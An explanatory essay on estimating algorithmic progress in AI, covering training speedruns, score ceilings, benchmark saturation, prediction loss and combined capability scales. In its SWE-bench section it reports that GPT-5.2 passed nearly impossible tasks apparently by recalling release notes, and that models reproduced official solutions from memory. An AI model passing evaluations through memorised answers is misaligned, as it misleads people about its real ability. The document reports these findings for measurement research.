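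The gains faded even though contributors kept setting new records. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026. The 20 improvements up to January 2025 cut the record time by an average of 13% each, and the next 56 by an average of 1.3%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers a good spell in 2025, but each of the 16 changes it lists saved only between half a second and four seconds.

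The early pace was so high largely because useful ideas already existed. METR classified each record by where its main idea came from. Most of the first 20 borrowed or adapted known techniques, such as newer ways of encoding each word's position in a sentence. Only one introduced an original idea, the Muon optimiser, which is a rule for adjusting a model's weights during training. A third of later records were original. Over the whole 31-fold speed-up to March 2026, borrowed ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0 and original ideas 1.6.

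On a log scale, then, over half the progress came from applying what researchers already knew. When a new benchmark appears in an established field, many existing ideas have yet to be tried on it. Its early rate of progress therefore mainly measures how fast people apply those ideas, rather than how fast the field makes discoveries.

A second cause of fading is that a training run has several parts, and speeding up the same part repeatedly helps less each time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe how this produces "growth spurts". Suppose two parts each take half the running time. Making one of them ten times faster speeds up the whole run by a factor of 1.8. Making the same part ten times faster again speeds up the run by only another 9%. Some parts also have little room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a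 chip's capacity, using the rest can at most double the program's speed.

Progress can pick up again when people work on another part of the system or find a new approach. Brunborg's run gave the model hints looked up from short word sequences, known as n-grams. On a log scale, the resulting sixfold gain was larger than all the other improvements since the start of 2025 combined. Memorised word sequences may help a very small model more than a large one, so this gain is not necessarily progress in language modelling generally.

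More effort does not guarantee a change of this kind. The company Prime Intellect had AI agents work on the speedrun and recorded about 10,000 runs. The agents were good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. METR likewise judged that none of the four records AI systems had helped to set by April 2026 involved a deep new idea. METR adds that the official history omits failed attempts, so it can't show how much work each success took.

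### Whether to count from the contest or from GPT-2

The speedrun began in 2024, but its target dates from 2019, so the estimate depends heavily on which starting date is used. Counted from 2024, a 31-fold gain in 22 months is a log rate of 1.9 a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of Gundlach's team, instead spreads a gain of about 30-fold over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives an improvement of 1.6 times a year, or a log rate of 0.48. With the same hardware growth as before, the algorithmic share is 84% counting from 2024 and 58% counting from 2019.

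The longer period is better for estimating how fast the field advanced, because the early records drew heavily on research from those years. The result still depends on what is counted. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold from 2019 to 2026, a log rate of 0.94. METR says a nearly identical estimate includes software that makes better use of the same chips, as well as methods that need fewer operations. Under this wider definition, the algorithmic share is 73%.

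Other figures for GPT-2 show that progress on an old task can be faster than when the task was new. The largest version of the model cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. According to *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy matched it in 2024 for $672, and cheaper hardware accounted for about a tenfold reduction in cost. Everything else reduced the cost by a factor of about 6 over five years. Willison (2026) quotes a cost of about $73 in January 2026, another ninefold reduction in roughly two years on the same generation of chips.

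The log rate, excluding hardware, was therefore about 0.4 a year in the first five years and 1.1 a year in the next two. The comparison is imprecise, because the two reproductions used different tests for matching GPT-2, and better training text explains some of the savings. But the acceleration is plausible, because few people had a reason to train GPT-2 cheaply before 2024, when doing so became a competition. A benchmark's maturity depends on how hard people have worked on it as well as on its age.

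Some of the gains from a contest may also be specific to it. By 18 October 2024, speedrunners had made the small model 3.4 to 3.8 times faster to train. When Jordan scaled up that day's version about twelve times, to 1.5 billion parameters, it matched GPT-2 for $233 instead of $576. This cut the cost by a factor of 2.5, so most but not all of the improvement carried over to the larger model.

### Other training contests

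Two other contests had similarly fast starts. DAWNBench measured the cost of training an image classifier to ResNet-50's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown report that participants cut this cost from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. The number of operations needed for the same accuracy fell only tenfold in four years. The 184-fold drop also reflects cheaper cloud computing, newer chips and better use of them. *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* introduces a contest for models that make predictions from tables of data. The contest uses a single chip of a fixed type, and its record was already 81 times faster than its baseline when the paper appeared.

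Both figures fit the idea that a new contest quickly removes inefficiencies that nobody had bothered with. Neither says what happened later.

MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark with several rounds of results, is poorly suited to this question. It measures how long companies take to train a model to a set quality and lets them use as many chips as they like. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that in round 6.0 Microsoft Azure trained a model with 405 billion parameters in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 chips. A faster time in the next round could come from newer chips, more chips or better software, so only results on identical hardware could show whether algorithmic progress had slowed.

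### Breakthroughs after a slowdown

A slowdown on a benchmark can end abruptly. In the 2013 report, Grace saw steeply diminishing gains in machine-learning accuracy. AlexNet had appeared the year before, and deep learning went on to transform the field over the next decade. Score ceilings may explain part of the slowdown Grace saw, but projecting it forward would have missed that progress.

The largest gains can also fall outside the measured period. The ImageNet record begins with AlexNet, so it excludes the gain AlexNet made over earlier systems, none of which had reached its accuracy. Hernandez and Brown suggest that an older game-playing program could easily have needed 1,000 times more computation to match AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go. They expect algorithms to improve fastest before a new capability first appears, in which case a record that starts with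 the first success misses the period of fastest improvement.

### Gains that grow with computation

The measured rate can also change because the systems get larger. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models on the same web text. They compared a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer without four later improvements, and an LSTM based on the best designs from before the Transformer. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. For each design, the researchers found the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of computation and fitted the equation

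loss = 1.9 + a × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of operations used in training, 1.9 is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and a and α depend on the design. A larger α means the design benefits more from extra computation. α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

The modern Transformer's compute-equivalent gain over the LSTM, found by setting their losses equal, is proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's computation. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. This rate is close to that of the measured rise mentioned earlier, from 6.3-fold at 10^15 operations to 26-fold at roughly 3 × 10^16. The same calculation for the retro and modern Transformers gives a factor of only 1.1 for each tenfold increase, so the modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one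 hardly depends on scale.

Most of the individual improvements were small. Rotary encoding, one way of representing word order, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 1.44. A newer activation function, which determines how each unit in the network responds to its inputs, reduced it by a factor of 1.17. Choosing among three common training schedules made a difference of less than 5%.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 2 × 10^23 operations, their estimate of the scale of leading models in 2025, and estimated a total gain of 21,400-fold over the LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 846, and the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training text contributed a factor of nearly 10. Together, these two changes account for 91% of the gain on a log scale.

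These totals are very uncertain because the frontier is millions of times beyond the scale of the experiments. A factor of 2.4 for each tenfold increase in computation compounds to more than 1,000 between 10^15 and 10^23 operations, so a small error in α would change the total greatly. In a sensitivity analysis for the computation available in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues' central estimate was 3,360-fold. Changing the difference between the two values of α by 25% gave totals from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 operations. Without that constraint, the totals ranged from 17 to more than two million.

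The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and far less time on LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap. They also did not run experiments on training data or on ways of splitting text into units. Their measurements support the claim that the Transformer's advantage grew over the range they tested, but don't show whether it kept growing at the same rate across another six or seven orders of magnitude.

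If the Transformer's advantage over older LSTMs grows with computation, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older algorithm serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers that use the same algorithm but more computation each year. Only part of each network is active for each word, which makes these models about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers at any scale. Compared with ordinary Transformers, the gain is always twofold, so the estimated rate of progress is zero. Compared with LSTMs, the gain grows by about 63% a year, even though the algorithm stays the same.

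The AlexNet target and the speedrun both hold performance at a level that small systems can reach, so they miss gains that appear only in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings of Gundlach's team as an improvement of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at the frontier. If hardware improves by 0.35 natural-log units a year, algorithms account for 54% of combined progress at small scale and 72% at the frontier. A benchmark that stays small could therefore appear to fade with age compared with one that follows the largest models, even if both were equally old and researchers were making discoveries at a constant pace.

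## What does a score ceiling do to measured improvement?

A score ceiling makes late improvements look smaller than early ones of the same size. It can also make the contributions of algorithms and computation look unequal when they were equal, and it makes estimates taken near the ceiling unreliable.

### How a ceiling compresses progress

Accuracy can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't exceed 100%. Researchers often describe its path with a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

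The curve is easiest to work with in terms of odds. If a system answers a fraction p of the questions correctly, its odds of a correct answer are p/(1 − p). An accuracy of 50% gives odds of 1, and 95% gives odds of 19. The logistic curve assumes that the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₁₀(A × C)

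As before, A is the algorithmic gain and C is the growth in computation, so their product is the growth in effective compute. The constant a sets the starting score, and b is how much each tenfold increase in effective compute adds to the log-odds. The examples in this section set b to 1, so a tenfold increase multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72.

A tenfold increase raises accuracy from 50% to 73% (odds from 1 to 2.72), a gain of 23 points. The same increase raises accuracy from 95% to only 98.1% (odds from 19 to 51.6), a gain of 3 points.

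If effective compute grew tenfold every year, a system that started at 50% would score 73%, 88%, 95% and 98% over the next four years. Its annual gains would be 23, 15, 7 and 3 points, so progress would appear to slow as the benchmark aged, even though the pace never changed. Below 50%, the distortion is reversed. A system that started at 1.8% would score 4.7%, 12%, 27% and 50% over the same period, so steady progress would look like acceleration.

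Real benchmarks don't follow the curve exactly, because their questions differ in difficulty. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a mathematical model in which each question has its own difficulty. A question best distinguishes the leading systems when its difficulty is close to their ability, because they all answer much easier questions correctly and all fail much harder ones. As systems improve, the useful part of a fixed benchmark shrinks to its hardest questions.

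Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions. The best system always answers 450 of them correctly and has an even chance on each of the other 50, so it scores 95% on average. Adding 1 to its log-odds on the 50 hard questions raises its accuracy on them from 50% to 73%, but its overall score rises by only 2.3 points. Dropping the 450 easy questions would make both the gain in points and the random error ten times larger, because both come from the same 50 questions.

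### How a ceiling shifts credit

Because the curve flattens, an early input raises the score more than an equal input that comes later. Suppose a field starts at 50%, and algorithms and computation each improve a hundredfold, with each improvement adding 2 to the log-odds. The algorithmic share is then 50% under the share formula.

If the algorithms improve first, accuracy rises from 50% to 88.1%, and the extra computation then raises it to 98.2%. In that order, algorithms account for 38.1 of the 48.2 points gained, or 79%. If the computation increases first, computation accounts for 79% of the gain and algorithms for 21%.

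A researcher who adds up points year by year could easily treat a point near the ceiling as worth the same as a point in the middle. Even with accurate scores, this would overstate the contribution of algorithms if most of the new ideas came early in a benchmark's life and most of the spending on computers came later. The bias would be reversed if the field first ran its old methods on bigger machines and only then improved them.

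The Shapley value, which averages over both orders, gives the correct 50% here, but it works less well when the contributions are unequal. Suppose algorithms add 1 to the log-odds and computation adds 3, so the correct algorithmic share is 25%. If the score starts at 50% and gains are measured in percentage points, the algorithmic share is 48% when algorithms are added first and 6% when they are added second, and the Shapley average is 27%. If the score starts at 95%, the average is 33%. Averaging therefore pulls the answer towards an equal split near the ceiling.

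### Measuring computation at a fixed score

Compute-equivalent gain avoids this bias if the researcher measures it at a fixed score. If a new algorithm reaches 90% accuracy with a tenth of the computation an old one needs, the gain is tenfold. It is still tenfold if the researcher expresses the target as a 10% error rate or as log-odds of 2.2, because each system needs the same computation to reach it. Any rescaling that keeps scores in the same order leaves the result unchanged. Hernandez and Brown measured their 44-fold gain on ImageNet this way.

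This method amplifies noise near the ceiling, where a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimated computation. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), so an error of one percentage point changes the log-odds by about 0.01/(p(1 − p)), which is 0.04 at a score of 50% and 0.21 at 95%. If b is 1, these errors change the estimated computation by factors of 10^0.04 and 10^0.21, or about 1.1 and 1.6.

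| Accuracy | Points gained from ten times the effective compute | Error in computation from a one-point error in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.1 | factor of 1.1 |
| 80% | 11.6 | factor of 1.2 |
| 90% | 6.1 | factor of 1.3 |
| 95% | 3.1 | factor of 1.6 |
| 98% | 1.3 | factor of 3.2 |

These errors can distort the estimated algorithmic share. Suppose a new algorithm with a true tenfold gain raises accuracy from 95% to 98.1%. If the second score is off by up to one percentage point in either direction, the estimated gain could range from 3.7-fold to 57-fold. If computation also grew tenfold, the estimated algorithmic share would then be between 36% and 64%, instead of 50%. The same error after a rise from 50% to 73.1% would leave the estimated share between 49% and 51%.

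Chance errors, measured in percentage points, get smaller as accuracy rises. On a benchmark of 500 questions, the standard error, which measures the typical size of a chance error, is 2.2 points at 50% accuracy and 1.0 at 95%. This offsets only part of the problem, because the standard error converted into computation still grows, from a factor of 1.2 at 50% to a factor of 1.6 at 95%. Mistakes in grading or in the questions may not shrink at all.

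Many benchmark studies don't report such errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A target score in the middle of the scale reduces noise, but a low target can miss gains that appear only in strong systems. One remedy is to combine benchmarks of different difficulty on a common scale, so that a harder one replaces an easier one before scores on the easier one reach the ceiling. Chess has a related problem, because very strong programs mostly draw with each other.

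### Ceilings set by faulty problems

The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some test problems have wrong reference answers or unfair grading. If a model can pass only a fraction c of the problems, the odds in the logistic formula become p/(c − p). A researcher who assumes a ceiling of 100% will underestimate progress as scores approach the true ceiling.

Suppose a system improves from 80% to 85% on a benchmark where 10% of the problems are impossible. If we assume a ceiling of 100%, this improvement corresponds to a 2.2-fold increase in effective compute. With the true ceiling of 90%, it corresponds to a 5.7-fold increase, because the system has halved its failures on the solvable problems.

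SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects, shows how uncertain a ceiling can be. In each task, an AI system has to change a program's code to fix a reported problem, and it succeeds if the new code passes tests the system can't see. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026.

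To find out why, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific details that a correct solution didn't need. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

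The faulty problems number about 82, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no system could pass any of them, the ceiling would be 83.6%, and the best systems would be less than 3 points below it. The same rise of 6 points then has two very different readings:

| Assumed ceiling | Growth in effective compute | Algorithmic share if computation doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.2-fold | 14% |
| 83.6% | 18-fold | 76% |

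The doubling of computation is an invented figure, and the growth rates depend on assuming that b is 1. But the comparison shows that a few dozen bad problems can reverse a conclusion about what drove progress.

The 83.6% ceiling is probably not a firm limit, because a system can pass an unfair test if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems it considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning contained details from the project's later release notes. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could reproduce parts of some tasks or their official solutions from memory. The 31 problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the whole rise over the six months. OpenAI doesn't claim that memorisation caused that rise, but more memorisation could explain a change of this size as easily as better programming could.

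Esposito and Zhang expect the remaining signal in an ageing benchmark to lie in its hardest problems. The audit suggests a serious difficulty with relying on these, because faulty problems stay unsolved and so accumulate there. In SWE-bench Verified, faulty problems outnumbered sound ones among the hardest problems.

Faulty problems can also raise scores. OpenAI initially recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited the tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% of them to be broken, and software engineers in a separate review judged 34.1% to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

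The best system had already scored above 80%, although no system could score much above 70% if every broken task were impossible. Lenient tests that let incomplete solutions pass partly explain the higher score. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A system may also guess or remember an unstated requirement. To find the ceiling, a researcher therefore needs to know both how many tasks are faulty and whether each fault raises or lowers the score.

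### How many benchmarks are saturated?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studies 60 benchmarks for language models. It calls a benchmark saturated when the best systems score near the highest level achieved and can't be reliably told apart. If they can't be told apart but are far from a ceiling, it calls the benchmark stagnant, and a new kind of model may restart progress.

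To measure this, they take the gap between the best and fifth-best scores and divide it by the standard error of that gap. If the result is R, the saturation index is

S = exp(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues class a value of at least 0.7 as high saturation and at least 0.9 as very high. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation.

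The count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues estimate the error. Because a few of the benchmarks are enormous, they use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, and the best system scores 90% and the fifth-best 87%. Counting the 400 questions as 20 gives a standard error of about 10 points and an index of 0.92, which is very high, whereas counting all 400 gives a standard error of 2.3 points and an index of 0.17, which is low.

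Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice on their own data. Switching to the full number of questions kept the benchmarks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The index is therefore much better for comparing benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated. It also doesn't include how far scores are from the ceiling. Five systems that all score around 20% can produce a high value, so some of the 29 benchmarks may be stagnant rather than saturated.

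Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The proportion with high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% among those more than 60 months old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. In a regression that estimated the effects of several properties at once, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Saturation was higher in older benchmarks and lower in those with more questions. The effect of question count is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index.

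The choice of benchmarks may have weakened the link between age and saturation. Akhtar and colleagues drew mainly on highly cited benchmarks and those that appeared in at least five reports from major AI developers, and they required up-to-date results. They acknowledge that widely used benchmarks may be overrepresented. Developers sometimes stop reporting a saturated benchmark, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified, so the old ones still in use may be those that were unusually slow to saturate. The study also compares different benchmarks at one time rather than following each as it ages.

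A benchmark's age is a poor guide to whether a score ceiling will affect an estimate. More than 40% of the youngest group of benchmarks already had high saturation, while some old benchmarks written by experts still separated the best systems. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to saturation, though only four benchmarks did this.

### ARC-AGI-3 from floor to ceiling

Top scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose through most of the scale in less than a year. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all the games. Leading AI models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results from the foundation that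 Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

The two setups make it possible to see the same model in the middle of the scale and at the top. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, could spend more or less effort on reasoning before each move. These are its scores in September, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
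|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

On the standard setup, each increase in effort raised the score, for a total difference of 24 points. On the adapted setup, the scores hardly differed and didn't rise consistently with effort. The score ceiling alone would produce most of this narrowing. If the adapted setup added the same amount to the log-odds at every level of effort, the 24-point difference would shrink to one point (98.4% to 99.4%). The measured difference was 0.2 points. Extra effort may have stopped helping on the adapted setup, but we can't tell from scores this close to the ceiling.

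Scores near the ceiling can easily produce absurd estimates. On the logistic curve with b = 1, the difference between 98.4% and 99.9% would correspond to a 600-fold increase in effective compute, yet the run that scored 99.9% used a lower level of effort than one of the two runs that scored 98.4%. A score of 100% gives no finite estimate, because its log-odds are infinite. Between September and November, the rise from 62.7% to 70.3% on the standard setup corresponds to a 2.2-fold increase, while the adapted setup allows no estimate.

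Scores near zero can obscure as much progress as scores near the ceiling. Starting scores of 0.1% and 0.9% are both "under 1%", but on the same curve they differ about 160-fold in effective compute. The total progress since March therefore cannot be estimated reliably, even though the latest score on the standard setup is in a good range for measurement.

The setup could also count as part of the algorithm. The adapted version keeps the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of these two features on an older model, GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the adapted setup raised the score by 36 points and reduced the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. If the setup counts as part of the algorithm, this is algorithmic progress,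 and a comparison over time must include the setup at both dates. Comparing the standard setup in March with the adapted one in November would mix progress in the models with a change in how people ran them.

### Requiring consistent answers

A stricter scoring rule can move systems away from the ceiling without harder questions. If a system has to answer a question correctly in all four of four attempts, and its errors are independent, an accuracy of 96% becomes 85% and an accuracy of 98% becomes 92%, so the difference between them grows from 2 points to 7.

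*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 86%. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so impossible questions can't explain the missing points.

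The fall to 86% shows that the failures were spread across questions. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions and always passed the rest would score 97% whether it had to pass one try or all four. Repeated tries therefore add information about reliability. If errors are independent, however, the stricter rule only stretches the scale, magnifying measurement errors as well as differences between systems.

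The results also depend on how Kelly and colleagues chose the questions. They built each group from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This keeps out questions that were already too easy, but it also lets in some that a model failed through bad luck, just as choosing problems on which an old solver was slow lets in some on which it was slow by chance.

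Stretching the scale also changes the share of the gain attributed to algorithms. In the earlier example, algorithms raised accuracy from 50% to 88.1% and computation then raised it to 98.2%, so algorithms accounted for 79% of the gain. If a system must be right four times out of four, the scores become 6%, 60% and 93%, and the algorithms' share falls to 62%. If it must be right sixteen times out of sixteen, the scores are close to 0%, 13% and 75%, and the share is only 18%. In every case, algorithms contribute half of the increase in the log-odds of being right on a single attempt.

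## How is progress measured when no language-model benchmark lasts long enough?

Language-model benchmarks usually go from too hard to too easy within a few years, so researchers can't use a single one to measure the long-run rate of algorithmic progress. Instead, they measure how well models predict a fixed text, combine many benchmarks into one scale, or track the cheapest model at each level of ability. Their central estimates range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

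MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions, was useful for a typically short time. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%, when MMLU appeared in 2020, and the older GPT-2 did little better than guessing. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Most of the measurable progress therefore came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and a trend line through MMLU scores would have very few useful points.

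A trend line also needs an estimate of each model's training computation. Companies often don't publish this figure, as Epoch AI explains in its 2026 review of the evidence.

### Prediction loss on fixed text

Prediction loss stays useful for longer than a benchmark score because it is informative for both weak and strong models. Researchers often report it as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

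*Algorithmic progress in language models* used loss to cover the years from 2012 to 2023. The researchers collected more than 400 models tested on three standard collections of text, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They started from an equation for the loss of a Transformer:

loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of the model's adjustable parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model could remove. The other letters are constants. To represent better algorithms, the researchers multiplied N and D each by a factor that grows exponentially with the date, as if each year's models had more parameters and more training text than they really did. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two gains multiply. If each factor doubled every 16 months, the combined gain would double every 8 months.

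The researchers compared about 90 versions of this equation by how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. This is an algorithmic gain of 2.7-fold a year, with a range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. If training computation grows fivefold a year, as it has for leading language models since 2020, the algorithmic share is 38%, with a range from 27% to 51%.

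Loss has a serious gap as a measure of recent models because it covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not the later stage in which reinforcement learning teaches it to reason through problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers and published figures for OpenAI's models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. The table gives some figures from this exchange, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The index is Anthropic's version of a scale that combines many benchmarks.

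| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. o1 scores 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, with no change in loss. None of that gain would count as algorithmic progress in a study that relied on loss, although reasoning models were among the most important inventions of the period.

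Pretraining loss and combined benchmarks show progress speeding up at different times. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The combined benchmarks show no jump of that size in 2026, but they show the pace of progress nearly doubling in 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that loss depends on the text used and on how a model splits it into units, which makes it hard to compare models from different families.

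### When developers differ in the quality of their algorithms

The equation in *Algorithmic progress in language models* assumes that every developer has equally good algorithms in any given year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption could make the estimate of progress too high or too low.

Suppose the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most text. Their models have a low loss for both reasons, but the equation doesn't account for differences in algorithms between developers, so both effects are attributed to the text. The equation then overestimates the benefit of extra text and underestimates algorithmic progress. The bias reverses if developers with weaker algorithms make up for them with more text. A developer might also stop adding text early because it has a clear lead.

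Whitfill measured the effect in a simulation that used the real dates and amounts of training text but invented losses. The true rate of progress in the use of text was 45% a year. The estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithmic quality and the amount of text was 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. If the same errors affected log rates of progress in computation, and hardware growth was 0.35 a year, a true algorithmic share of 56% would appear as 32% or 73%. The size of the error depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

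Some evidence suggests that the published estimate is too high. The exponent β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, but about 0.04 in the fitted equation. The rate of algorithmic progress is a fraction with β in the denominator, so if the experimental value is right, the smaller one would overstate progress about ninefold. The gain would then shrink from 2.7-fold a year to 1.12-fold, and the algorithmic share, with training computation growing fivefold a year, would drop from 38% to 6%. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. The original researchers attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data, but one of them, writing in Epoch AI's review, accepts that the objection could be devastating.

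An experiment avoids the problem, because the researcher decides how much computation each algorithm gets. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. A model has lower loss on text similar to its training data, so they couldn't compare the models by loss on a fixed text. They used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead, although it is a noisier measure.

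With 10^19 operations of training, newer text gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. If the two multiply, the combined gain is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Newer recipes alone improved efficiency by 1.24-fold a year, so the estimate depends heavily on whether better data counts as algorithmic progress. Most published estimates implicitly include gains from better data. The experiment covers only public methods and small models, and companies may have made faster progress in private.

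### Joining benchmarks into one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Their equation is the logistic curve from the previous section, with a difficulty for each benchmark:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ converts log-odds into a percentage. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise from near 0% to near 100% as capability increases.

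Models with scores on more than one benchmark make it possible to put the benchmarks on a common scale. In an invented example, an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, and both it and a hard benchmark have a slope of 1. Model X scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model Y scores 88% on the easy benchmark, so its capability is 2. Y also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, which means its capability is 1 below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model Z scores 73% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is 4. Z is therefore 4 units ahead of X, though no benchmark has scores for both models. In practice the slope of the hard benchmark is also unknown, and estimating it takes at least one more model with scores on both benchmarks.

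Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, covering about a fifth of the possible pairs of models and benchmarks, and left out any model with fewer than four scores. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best predicted all the scores together. The scale has no natural zero or unit, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. To set the scale, they gave the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

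On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Capability on this scale also predicts a measure from outside the benchmarks, the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes people. Capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of this length, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks.

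To separate algorithms from computation, Ho and colleagues used a second equation:

capability = k × ln(training computation) + q

In this model, q is the quality of a model's algorithms and data, and k is how much capability rises with computation. They estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe, where q stays the same. Differences between developers therefore can't distort k, which answers part of Whitfill's objection. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, q rose by 0.297 a year, so the annual algorithmic gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. The units cancel in this fraction, so it doesn't matter which benchmark sets them.

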